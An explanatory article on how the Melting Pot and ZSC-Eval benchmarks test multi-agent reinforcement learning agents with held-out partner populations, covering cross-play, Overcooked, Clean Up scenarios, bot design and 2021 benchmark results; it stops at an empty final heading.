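# Held-out partner populations in Melting Pot and ZSC-Eval

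## Why test an agent with partners it has not trained with?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by acting in the same environment. An agent can play very well with the partners it trained with and fail with almost any others. Two test suites, Melting Pot and ZSC-Eval, check for this by pairing the agent with held-out partners, which are players it did not train with. Each suite draws these partners from a pool that its designers assembled beforehand. Researchers at DeepMind released Melting Pot in 2021, and a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ZSC-Eval.

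### Games, policies and partners

In this field, a multi-agent game is a simulated world with two or more players. At each time step, every player observes some or all of the world and picks an action, and the actions together determine what happens next and how much reward each player gets. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action based on what the player has observed and done so far. In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a poor policy, plays many episodes, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. The total reward over an episode is called the return.

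An agent needs a partner to train with, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, has worked very well for Go and poker. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why that success need not carry over to cooperation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for the worst can only benefit from its opponent's mistakes. It may expect 3 points and get 7 when a human blunders. When both players share the payoff, an agent that expects its partner to take the best branch, worth 8 points, may get only 1 if the partner takes a different one.

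An agent can fail with new partners even if it made no mistakes in training. Suppose two cooks in a narrow kitchen keep meeting face to face in the aisle. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they collide. A pass scores 1 and a collision scores 0. Neither side is better, so a self-play run settles on one by accident, both copies of the agent agree, and the pair scores a perfect 1. If ten agents are trained separately this way, and five learn to keep left and five right, all ten have perfect self-play scores. But when each is paired with the other nine, 50 of the 90 ordered pairings end in a collision.

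Pairing agents from separate training runs or methods is called cross-play. The usual calculation, which Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out for two players, puts S training runs in a square grid. The entry J(i, j) is the return when the agent from run i takes the first role and the agent from run j takes the second. Average self-play is the mean of the diagonal, and average cross-play is the mean of everything else:

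$$\overline{SP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i}J(i,i)\qquad\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(i,j)$$

In the kitchen, the first number is 1 and the second is 40/90, or about 0.44. More self-play would not shrink the gap, because every agent already plays perfectly with a copy of itself.

### A new partner is a new environment

From one player's point of view, a partner with a fixed policy is part of the world, much like a door that opens on a schedule. Write T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent does a and the partner does b. If the partner chooses b with probability π(b | s), the agent in effect faces a one-player world with the transition rule

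$$T_{\pi}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

Changing an agent's partner leaves the map, the objects and the rules of the game the same, but it changes what happens after the agent acts. A policy that was ideal with the old partner may be useless with the new one.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses unfamiliar partners to create new tests with less work. They argued that building a new test environment for a single agent takes about as much work as designing a new computer game, whereas reinforcement learning can supply new partners for an existing game. DeepMind's announcement of the suite, *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to cope with changes in how other drivers behave as well as changes in weather and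 lighting. Researchers had studied the social kind of variation much less.

Leibo and colleagues compared testing agents with unfamiliar partners to ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark whose test photographs are kept out of training. An agent that has memorised its training partner will do badly with a new one, just as a classifier that has memorised its training photographs will do badly on new ones. The comparison is good but inexact. A photograph's correct label stays the same whatever the classifier answers, whereas a partner reacts to the agent, so the test unfolds differently for each agent. There is also no natural collection of partners to sample from, so someone has to decide which unfamiliar partners to include.

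### From Axelrod's tournaments to Overcooked

Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the 1980s are the best-known early test of this sort. He invited academics and computer hobbyists to submit programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63. The entrants knew only some of the programs they would face. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of such games, reports that people wrote the new strategies for the second tournament with knowledge of the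 14 old ones.

Tit for Tat's victory in Axelrod's second tournament depended partly on which other programs were entered. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the replays, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, third in the original ranking, won about 31%. When they added strategies from a modern library, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to Tit for Tat and that several lesser-known entries did well in a more varied field.

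Carroll and colleagues brought the problem to deep reinforcement learning with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, now one of ZSC-Eval's two environments. Two cooks move around a grid kitchen that both can see in full. Each cook has six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with the tile in front. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the cooks a shared reward of 20 points. Episodes in that study ran for 400 steps, so a return of 200 means the cooks delivered ten soups in that time.

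The kitchen's layout determines how much the cooks need each other. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on each of the five original layouts. The table below shows their average returns, with the last column giving cross-play returns after a change to training that is explained shortly.

| Layout | What the kitchen is like | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play, varied starts |
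|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room where the cooks easily bump into each other | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas; each cook can make soup alone, but each has a shorter walk for different jobs | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | A tight loop, with onions, dishes and serving in one corner and pots in the opposite one | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving on the other; neither cook can finish a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
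| Counter Circuit | A larger loop around a long counter; handing onions across is quicker than carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

ZSC-Eval keeps all of these kitchens except Cramped Room. It adds kitchens that require more coordination, such as Blocked Corridor, where a passage wide enough for only one cook connects the two halves. It also adds versions with several recipes, some of which use tomatoes.

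Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, about 16 games per layout, and split the recordings in two. They trained a program to imitate human play from each half, then used one imitation as a training partner and kept the other for testing. Self-play agents did far worse with the held-out imitation than with themselves, while an agent trained with the first imitation did much better with the held-out one. The pattern was weaker when the agents played with 60 people recruited online. The agent trained with the imitation came out ahead on three of the five layouts and was roughly level on the other two. In the Coordination Ring layout, self-play agents usually expected players to go around in one direction for any given part of the task. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the human gave way.

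An agent may fail with a stranger because their conventions clash, or simply because the stranger leads it into situations it has never practised, such as a plate left on an odd counter. Carroll and colleagues considered something like the second explanation and thought it unlikely. Gessler and colleagues tested it by letting agents from different runs play together, saving every tenth state, and using those states as starting points for further training. That training was still pure self-play, so no two runs could agree on a convention. In Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar states caused most of the failure there. Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents have trained on a wide enough range of states and is a poor benchmark for coordination. That seems too strong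 for Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but 71 points of the 118-point gap remained. Clashing directions could well account for part of the remainder. All of these pairings were between agents, so the result doesn't settle why people had trouble.

### Other-Play and the limits of cross-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name zero-shot coordination, or ZSC, for cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without further training. The paper illustrates the problem with two strangers who each pull one of ten levers and share a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, the players can only guess, and they succeed one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Self-play still settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, so two agents from separate runs match about one time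 in nine. The 0.9-point lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one both players can single out.

Other-Play is a training method that reaches this answer. It randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game, separately for each player, so that the two copies cannot come to rely on arbitrary labels. It would not help in the kitchen with only left and right, because neither side stands out. Hu and colleagues tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25 points in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Agents trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play, which shuffled the card colours, raised the cross-play score to 15.32 with almost no drop in self-play.

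Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. Yet in cross-play, the self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of a training run. The players weren't experts, which must have lowered both scores. Even so, a bot can play well with agents trained the same way and still play poorly with other partners.

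The standard test still pairs agents trained by the same method from different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked whether differences in implementation would change the results. They trained Other-Play agents for a cooperative game called Yokai, using 22 variants of the code, and kept the 11 variants that played competently. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between seeds of one variant and 4.85 between variants, so implementation made little difference. But every partner in that experiment had learned by Other-Play. This fits the problem as Hu and colleagues defined it, in which designers agree on a learning method in advance, but that agreement doesn't cover people or agents trained by other methods.

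### Who plays the stranger

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the partners used in earlier Overcooked tests into six kinds. People are the obvious choice because they are certainly unfamiliar to the agent and they vary. But they are expensive, and nobody can rerun the same session with them after each change to an algorithm. Models trained to imitate human data can be rerun, but they copy people rather poorly. The ones that Carroll and colleagues made sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, and needed a rule that forced a random move after three steps in one place.

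Separately trained self-play agents are easy to produce for a new game, but they often resemble the partners that the tested agents trained with. Researchers have also used trained agents from rival ZSC methods, which adapt to their partners. These are also easy to obtain once the methods exist, but an agent may be tested with its own training partners, or even with itself, which inflates its score. Removing the overlapping pairs is also unfair, because each method then faces a different set of partners.

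Random agents take almost no effort to make and are unlike anything in training. But they cook very badly, so an agent's success with them is little evidence that it can work with a competent partner. With scripted specialists, a programmer can write exactly the behaviour that the test needs, but this takes a lot of work that can't be reused for the next game.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how a partner with a definite habit can expose a fault in an agent. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a human partner went only for tomatoes. The agent, which had trained with self-play agents and their earlier, weaker versions, ignored this and put onions in the pot, making a mixed soup that nobody had ordered and that earned nothing. A pool of partners who all want onion soup will not prepare an agent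 for this, however varied their routes round the kitchen, and testing with that pool would not reveal the fault. ZSC-Eval's designers produced partners with this kind of habit by altering the partners' rewards, which avoided the work of scripting them.

ZSC-Eval's ratings of the six kinds of partner deserve some caution because the paper uses them to argue for its own toolkit, which gets a favourable mark in every column. The ratings are also not entirely consistent with the rest of the paper, since the summary table lists scripted specialists as diverse, while the appendix expresses doubt that they are diverse enough.

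### Two suites for different games

Melting Pot covers far more kinds of game than ZSC-Eval. It includes pure competition, pure common interest, contests between teams, and mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Its games have two to sixteen players. ZSC-Eval uses only tasks with a shared goal, namely Overcooked and a football drill in which three attackers try to score past a defender and a goalkeeper.

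The meaning of a good score with unfamiliar partners depends on how the game assigns reward. In Overcooked, both cooks receive the same reward, so an agent cannot do well at its partner's expense. In Clean Up, one of Melting Pot's mixed-motive games, players earn reward by harvesting berries, which stop growing unless somebody leaves the harvest to clean a river. If an agent's partners reliably clean the river, it can score well by leaving that work to them.

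## How does Melting Pot build and use its background populations?

The game Clean Up is a useful example of Melting Pot's full procedure. Seven players each get 1 point for every apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution builds up steadily in a nearby river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly the apples grow. Each player has a beam that cleans a small stretch of river directly ahead, so nobody can clean from the orchard. Players can also zap each other, which removes the target from the game for 50 steps.

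In meltingpot-pz's independent port of *Clean Up*, the default settings give each step after the first 50 a 50% chance of dirtying another patch of river, and apples stop growing when the pollution level reaches 0.4. It is usually most efficient for two of the seven players to clean at once, but in the short run each player earns more as one of the five who don't. Botvinick and Leibo (2025) found that human groups did well at *Clean Up* when players could tell who was who and keep track of reputations, but failed when everyone was anonymous.

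### What the agents may train on

Leibo and colleagues define a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate is the game without its players. In Clean Up, it includes the orchard, the river, the beams and the point for each apple. The background population is a set of bots that DeepMind trained beforehand. In Clean Up, these bots fill some of the seven player slots, and the agents under test, called the focal population, fill the rest. Scenarios are only for testing, so focal agents may not train in them.

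Researchers may train on the substrate for as long as they like, but not with the bots. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the report on the second version, says that otherwise "anything goes". Researchers can run self-play for a billion steps, or make all the players share their rewards. They can also let the learning algorithm use the other players' observations and rewards, although a policy that relies on this information will do badly in the test, where it isn't available. DeepMind has released the bots publicly, so the ban on training with them depends on researchers keeping to it.

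Because the agents already know the substrate, a low score in a scenario should reflect unfamiliar partners rather than an unfamiliar map. The two aren't fully separate, because new partners can lead an agent into parts of a familiar game that it never explored, as the Overcooked experiments with varied starts showed. For example, a population that always let the river get fairly dirty in training may never have seen an orchard in full growth.

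### The focal per-capita return

Melting Pot scores a scenario by the average return of the focal agents. Leibo and colleagues define it as

$$\bar R(f\mid M,c,g)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,:\,c_i=1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim h}\big[R_i(\pi\mid M)\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M is the substrate and N is its number of players.
- f is the focal population, written as a probability distribution over policies. In DeepMind's own tests, it gives every agent from a training run the same chance of selection.
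- g is the background population, a distribution over the bots' policies.
- c is a list of N ones and zeros. The entry cᵢ is 1 if a focal agent fills slot i and 0 if a bot does, so the sum covers only the focal agents' slots.
- m is the number of focal agents, which is the sum of the cᵢ.
- h is the list (h₁, …, h_N), in which hᵢ is the distribution from which slot i draws its policy. It is f when cᵢ is 1 and g when cᵢ is 0.
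- π stands for the whole line-up of policies (π₁, …, π_N), and Rᵢ(π | M) is the expected total reward of player i with that line-up.
- 𝔼 takes an average over all the line-ups that can result when each slot draws its policy independently.

Consider a Clean Up scenario with four focal agents and three bots. If the focal agents have the first four slots, c = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and m = 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the focal agents' expected returns are 40, 55, 35 and 50, while the bots' are 120, 110 and 130. The score is then

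$$\frac{40+55+35+50}{4}=45$$

The bots' 360 points don't count toward the score. Including them would make the average over all seven players about 77. The bots affect the score only by changing what the focal agents earn, for instance by eating apples that grew because the focal agents cleaned.

Agapiou and colleagues prefer this measure to the total return of all players because that total is always zero in purely competitive games, so it can't be used to rank agents there. However, agents that do well by leaving the bots worse off still get a high score. Leibo and colleagues propose two secondary measures, the bots' own average return and how evenly the bots share it, as a possible indication of how the agents would affect people. The main score also ignores how returns are divided among the focal agents. If one agent had 180 points and three had none, the average would still be 45. Agapiou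 and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a game where agents can guard an orchard and keep everyone else out. Taking turns in the orchard would be fairer, but agents wouldn't score higher for it.

### Residents, visitors and copies

A scenario is in resident mode when focal agents outnumber bots, and in visitor mode when bots outnumber focal agents. Some scenarios split the slots evenly, such as a contest between a focal team of four and a bot team of four. Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain why both modes are needed. A manufacturer can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive well in either case.

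The right response to a bot can depend on which side is the majority. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat coloured berries, which ripen faster when more of the map is the same colour. The focal agents in the 2021 scenarios get twice as much reward for red berries as for any other colour. In one scenario, a lone bot keeps replanting patches in green, and the focal majority should zap it to limit the damage. In another, four focal agents join twelve bots that all plant green. The focal agents can't stop the bots, and planting red would only slow the ripening, so they should plant green too.

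The 2021 version had a third type of test, called universalization, which used no bots. It copied one policy from the focal population into every slot. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the moral question of what would happen if everyone behaved like you. Because the test needs no held-out partners, researchers could easily make it part of training, and then it would no longer measure generalization. Leibo and colleagues included it mainly to diagnose failures. Version 2.0's Clean Up scenarios don't include it, and Google DeepMind's current description of the suite lists only the other two aims, coping with a range of social situations and dealing with unfamiliar individuals.

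Universalization especially penalises a population with a fixed division of labour, but the ordinary scenarios penalise it too. In DeepMind's 2021 benchmark runs, seven agents trained together on Clean Up, and all seven played in every training episode. Such a population could settle into a pattern where agents A and B always clean and the other five always harvest. This would work well in training because A and B are always there. But in the test, each focal slot draws its agent independently, and the same agent can fill several slots, so A and B may both be missing.

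With four focal slots, the chance of drawing no cleaner at all is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^4\approx 0.26$$

and the chance of drawing exactly one is about 0.42. In roughly two episodes out of three, then, the focal agents have fewer than the two cleaners they relied on in training. Under universalization, the population fails every time. Five times out of seven, the test makes seven harvesters and the river fills with dirt. The other two times it makes seven cleaners, and nobody picks the apples.

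Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty. An agent can still specialise if it chooses its job in response to what the others are doing in that episode. In *Melting Pot Contest*, a report on a 2023 competition, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) suggest that Clean Up is handled more reliably when every agent spends some of its time cleaning and some harvesting. That is sensible advice if the agents' partners aren't known in advance. But if a designer controls which agents are deployed together, a fixed division of labour may work well, and a low Melting Pot score would undervalue it.

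### What version 2.0 added

The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and it lets players in the same game have different roles. A role determines what a player can observe and do, and may change what the player is rewarded for. In the new Allelopathic Harvest, for instance, eight players prefer red berries by default and eight prefer green.

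Agapiou and colleagues handle roles with a substrate factory, a function that takes a list of roles and returns a game with one player for each. Researchers can use the factory as much as they like and train separate agents for each role, but they don't know which list of roles a scenario will use, how many slots will go to focal agents, or which bots will fill the others. The test then draws each focal agent from those trained for the role it will play. Agents can therefore divide labour when the game assigns the roles, but the draws within each role are still independent.

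Researchers still use the bots. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports testing agents on a two-player version of Coop Mining, a substrate from version 2.0, with three official bots that the agents had not trained with.

### How the designers make a bot

Once the bots exist, a designer can declare a Melting Pot scenario by naming the substrate, the numbers of focal agents and background bots, and the set from which to draw the background bots, according to the official documentation. Most of the work is in making the bots, and Leibo and colleagues describe a procedure for specifying them, training them and checking their quality.

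A designer starts with an idea of how the bot should behave and looks for a reward that will produce it. Melting Pot's games record events, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and the designer can attach a reward to any of them. The reward can also depend on who was involved or where it happened. To get an altruist for Clean Up, a designer can reward the bot for cleaning instead of for eating. In Capture the Flag, where two teams try to seize each other's flag, the bots trained with these rewards:

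| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Zapping an opponent | 1 |
| Zapping the opponent who carries the flag | 2 |
| Returning a dropped flag to base | 3 |
| Picking up the opposing team's flag | 5 |
| Capturing the opposing team's flag | 25 |
| The opposing team capturing the flag | −25 |

Bots trained this way have an easier task than the focal agents, which must learn from images and the game's real reward without being told the rules. In most substrates, each image shows an area of 11 by 11 squares around the agent.

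The designers next choose which other players the bot should train with. The bot must cope with focal agents that didn't exist when it was trained, so the designers include some training partners that are likely to behave as focal agents would. For a rock-paper-scissors game, they trained specialists in each of the three moves alongside "free" bots, which learned from the game's ordinary reward. The free bots usually don't appear in the final scenario.

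Bots can also learn habits from their training partners without a special reward for them. In Chicken, a game in which playing "hawk" scores highest against a "dove" and lowest against another hawk, DeepMind trained some bots on the ordinary reward among players that mostly stuck to one of the two moves. These bots learned to look for partners that seemed to be preparing to play dove and then play hawk against them. A focal agent can beat them by pretending to prepare dove and then playing hawk itself.

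Melting Pot 2.0 gets some of its variety with less effort. In its cooking games, the "semi-skilled apprentice chef" is the skilled chef's policy saved earlier in training, and another partner never moves. For Allelopathic Harvest, the designers trained a larger set of bots and kept the ones that planted more green or more red than the others.

For quality control, each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, including some it trained with and some it didn't. The designers reject a bot that was trained to bring about a certain event but doesn't do so. This check catches failures such as a cleaner bot that doesn't clean, but it provides much less information about how a bot will behave among agents trained by methods not yet invented. Leibo and colleagues also describe no measure of how much the accepted bots differ from each other, so the variety in a background population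 depends largely on which partners the designers thought of.

### Puppets

Some habits are difficult to produce with a single reward. For example, a plain reward for cleaning would teach a bot to clean all the time, not only when others are cleaning. For such cases, DeepMind combines a neural network that learns several simple behaviours with a short hand-written script that chooses which one to use at any moment. Leibo and colleagues call this design a puppet.

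The network receives the current image and a goal, such as "clean" or "eat". The goal arrives as a list of zeros with a single 1, written g, and the network converts it into a learned list of numbers, e(g). This goes into a part of the network that has memory, together with the processed image. The network then produces several component policies and mixes them:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_z \alpha_z(e)\,\pi_z(a\mid x)$$

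Here x is what the bot has observed, a is an action, and π_z(a | x) is the probability that component policy z gives to that action. The softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, computes the weights α_z(e) from e.

Suppose that at some moment one of two components gives the cleaning action a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. If the goal "clean" produces weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the bot cleans with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If the goal "eat" reverses the weights, the probability drops to 0.14. The network learns which mixture suits each goal, without the designers assigning a component to each one.

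During training, the goal changes at random intervals and the network is rewarded for following the current goal, so it practices switching activities at any point in an episode. After training, the script chooses the goal. For the bot that cleans only when others do, the script sets the goal to "clean" if enough other players are cleaning and to "eat" otherwise. For a turn-taking bot, the script would only need to count steps.

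With this approach, the designer doesn't have to script walking to the river or aiming the beam, and can state the condition exactly instead of hoping that the bot learns it. But the bot's social behaviour is only as subtle as its script. The Clean Up reciprocators respond to how many others are cleaning, regardless of who they are, whereas the people in Botvinick and Leibo's study needed to identify one another in order to cooperate.

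### Clean Up's scenarios

The table lists the 2021 version's seven Clean Up scenarios with bots. Its last column gives the response that Leibo and colleagues recommend.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | Clean most of the time and rarely eat | Harvest |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Do the cleaning, without depending on particular members for it |
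| 2 | 3 | 4 | Clean for 250 steps, eat for 250, and so on | Eat while the bots clean, clean while they eat |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | The same, but eat first | Clean while the bots eat, eat while they clean |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | Cleans as long as at least one other player does | Keep one cleaner at the river |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Each cleans as long as at least two others do | Send two cleaners, then keep at least one there |
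| 6 | 6 | 1 | Cleans as long as at least two others do | Keep two cleaners at the river |

These recommendations come from reasoning about the bots' habits. Leibo and colleagues did not calculate the best possible policy for each scenario.

Always harvesting is the right policy in scenario 0, because the altruists clean the river and the focal agents collect no apples while cleaning. In scenario 1, the same policy leaves seven players in the orchard and nobody at the river, so the apples stop growing. Always cleaning would also fail, because the free riders would eat all the apples. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four focal agents clean at the same time. The apples then grow so fast that the three free riders can't finish them before the cleaners get back.

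No fixed schedule works with both groups of turn-taking bots. An agent that cleans for the first 250 steps and harvests for the next 250 complements the bots in scenario 3, so someone is always cleaning the river while someone else harvests. In scenario 2, the same agent cleans and harvests at the same times as the bots, so the river gets dirty whenever they all leave to harvest.

An agent also has to keep judging its partners as the episode goes on. For the first 250 steps, the turn-takers in scenario 2 look much like the altruists in scenario 0, so an agent that decides then to harvest for the rest of the episode will be right in scenario 0 but wrong in scenario 2. The turn-takers in scenario 3 look like free riders at first. An agent that permanently stops cooperating the first time someone lets it down would give up on them before their first cleaning shift.

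A more flexible rule would be to clean when fewer than two others are cleaning and harvest otherwise. Agents with this rule harvest when they are with altruists, divide the cleaning among themselves when they are with free riders, and clean while turn-takers harvest and harvest while they clean. The rule fails in scenario 6. Two focal agents start cleaning, the bot joins them, and each focal agent now sees two others cleaning. If one focal agent goes back to harvesting, the bot sees only one other cleaner and leaves too. The remaining agent can't keep the river clean enough alone. The focal agents do better if they accept three cleaners, one more than the game usually needs, because they can't keep exactly two with this bot.

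In scenario 5, once two focal agents have brought both bots to the river, each bot counts the other as one of the two cleaners it requires. One focal agent can then leave, and both bots will keep working. If the other focal agent also leaves, each bot sees only one other cleaner and stops, and the focal population has to send two agents to start them again. In scenario 4, one focal cleaner is enough from the start, and the bot joins it to form the efficient pair.

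Version 2.0 kept these scenario numbers but changed some of the bots. The turn-takers now switch every 200 steps. The reciprocator in scenario 4 waits for two other cleaners, and those in scenarios 5 and 6 wait for three. As a result, 2021 scores and later scores on the changed scenarios come from different tests. Version 2.0 also added two scenarios. Scenario 7 puts two focal agents among five of the stricter reciprocators, but its description says, without explanation, that at least three individuals from the focal population must clean at the start to get the bots going. In scenario 8, a single reciprocator starts by cleaning for at least 200 steps whatever the others do.

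A single policy could in principle do well in all of these scenarios, because it can depend on everything the agent has seen so far in the episode. In meltingpot-pz's version of the game, each player's observations include the number of others who cleaned in that step, but this number doesn't distinguish an altruist from a reciprocator that is cleaning. To tell them apart, the focal agents may have to stop cleaning and see whether the bot stops too. In scenario 5, it then takes two focal agents to get the bots cleaning again.

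## What did Melting Pot's scenarios show that training scores did not?

In some of Melting Pot's games, training scores don't show how well the agents play. King of the Hill, for example, is a zero-sum contest between two teams of four for control of a small area, so if all eight players come from the same training run, their average return is zero whether they are experts or beginners. When Leibo and colleagues tested teams trained by three algorithms against a team of held-out bots, the average returns were about −970, −978 and −3. Players that acted at random got −990, so two of the three algorithms had learned almost nothing that worked against this opponent.

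These figures come from the 2021 benchmark experiment. The three algorithms were A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, a newer method then among the best for single-agent games; and OPRE, designed for games with several players. Leibo and colleagues trained one group of agents per algorithm on each of the 21 substrates, for a billion steps per agent. They also trained "prosocial" versions, which shared their rewards during training, so that each agent learned to raise the group's average return. The ordinary, "selfish" versions learned only from their own rewards.

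V-MPO had the highest average score across all scenarios, followed by OPRE and then A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, but V-MPO scored higher than the other two in competitive ones such as King of the Hill. The ranking matters less than the cases where training and test scores did not match, because there was only one training run per game and the algorithms are now several years old.

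### Prosocial agents among strangers

Two of these cases are Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky. In Stag Hunt, eight players collect tokens for "stag" or "hare". A player can then fire a beam at another player to start an encounter, and the rewards depend on what the two have collected. Two stag players get 4 each. A hare player always gets 2, and a stag player who meets a hare player gets nothing. In Bach or Stravinsky, if two players make the same choice, one gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get nothing.

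The table shows the average returns of the A3C and OPRE agents in training and among different bots.

| Game and partners | A3C, selfish | A3C, prosocial | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, training | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt, bots that play stag | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt, bots that play hare | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, training | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
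| Bach or Stravinsky, bots that play Bach | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, bots that play Stravinsky | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

In training, the prosocial agents did about as well as the selfish ones, or better, but they did much worse among the bots. Leibo and colleagues call this overfitting. They explain that prosocial agents learn only to cooperate in training, so defectors can exploit them in the test.

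That explanation fits the bots that play hare, since an agent that keeps playing stag among them earns nothing, but it doesn't fit the bots that play stag, which are the partners a cooperative agent should want. The prosocial OPRE agents earned less than half as much with these bots as they had with each other. Bach or Stravinsky has no defectors, only bots with a fixed preference for one composer. The selfish agents' advantage there came almost entirely with the bots that play Bach, perhaps because the selfish groups had happened to settle on Bach in training. If so, another training run could have settled on Stravinsky and reversed the two scores.

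Besides being exploited, the prosocial agents were probably also hurt by time spent out of the game. In these token games, the player with the lower reward from an encounter leaves for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the rewards are equal, the player who didn't fire the beam leaves. This gives a selfish agent a good reason to fire first, but a prosocial agent in training has much less reason to, because it receives the same share of the group's reward whichever player stays. Among strangers that fire first, it could spend much of the episode out of the game.

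Leibo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their Prisoner's Dilemma results fit it. In one scenario, one focal agent plays among seven bots that almost always cooperate. Each encounter with a cooperator gives an agent a reward of 3 if it cooperates and 4 if it defects. Selfish A3C agents averaged 30.9 in this scenario, and prosocial ones averaged 5.7. The difference between 3 and 4 is too small to produce a fivefold gap, so the prosocial agents must have had far fewer encounters.

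Commons Harvest: Open is a better example of defectors exploiting cooperators. Sixteen players pick apples, which grow back only if some apples remain nearby. In training, the selfish groups stripped the patches and averaged about 16 apples per player, fewer than the 30 that random players got, presumably because random players left more apples to regrow. The prosocial groups averaged between 51 and 66 because they had learned to leave apples on the trees, but they hadn't learned to protect them from other players. When two bots that overharvest and zap other players replaced two members of the group, the prosocial averages fell to between 16 and 25. With six such bots they fell to between 5 and 14, while the selfish groups still got about 16.

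### Clean Up, where sharing rewards helped

Leibo and colleagues report that only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random in Clean Up. The table gives the returns for OPRE, V-MPO and the exploiters, which are selfish A3C agents trained directly on the test scenario.

| Partners in Clean Up | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, prosocial | V-MPO, selfish | V-MPO, prosocial | Exploiter |
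|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training group | 0.0 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| Four altruists (scenario 0) | 330.6 | 290.7 | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Three free riders (scenario 1) | 0.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| One reciprocator (scenario 4) | 76.8 | 124.9 | 65.8 | 250.5 | 160.3 |

The selfish groups ended training with no apples because nobody kept the river clean. The prosocial agents solved this by sharing rewards, so an agent that cleaned the river got a share of every apple its work produced. When three of the seven players were free riders, the prosocial agents still harvested some apples, but far fewer than in training.

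Agents with a low training score can also have skills that the score doesn't reflect. Selfish OPRE agents could pick apples, but they earned nothing with each other because there were none to pick. When altruists cleaned the river, which let apples grow, the selfish agents averaged 330.6, more than the prosocial OPRE agents.

The universalization test, in which one policy fills every slot, showed how much some groups depended on a division of labour. In Clean Up, the prosocial V-MPO agents' return dropped from 188.6 in training to 13.5 when all seven players were copies of one agent. The OPRE agents' average return dropped even more in a chemistry game where players must keep two cycles of reactions going, from 237.9 in training to 1.5 among copies of themselves. They still averaged between 139 and 178 in the scenarios with bots, so they scored much higher with unfamiliar bots than with seven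 extra copies of the same specialist.

### The 2022 rerun

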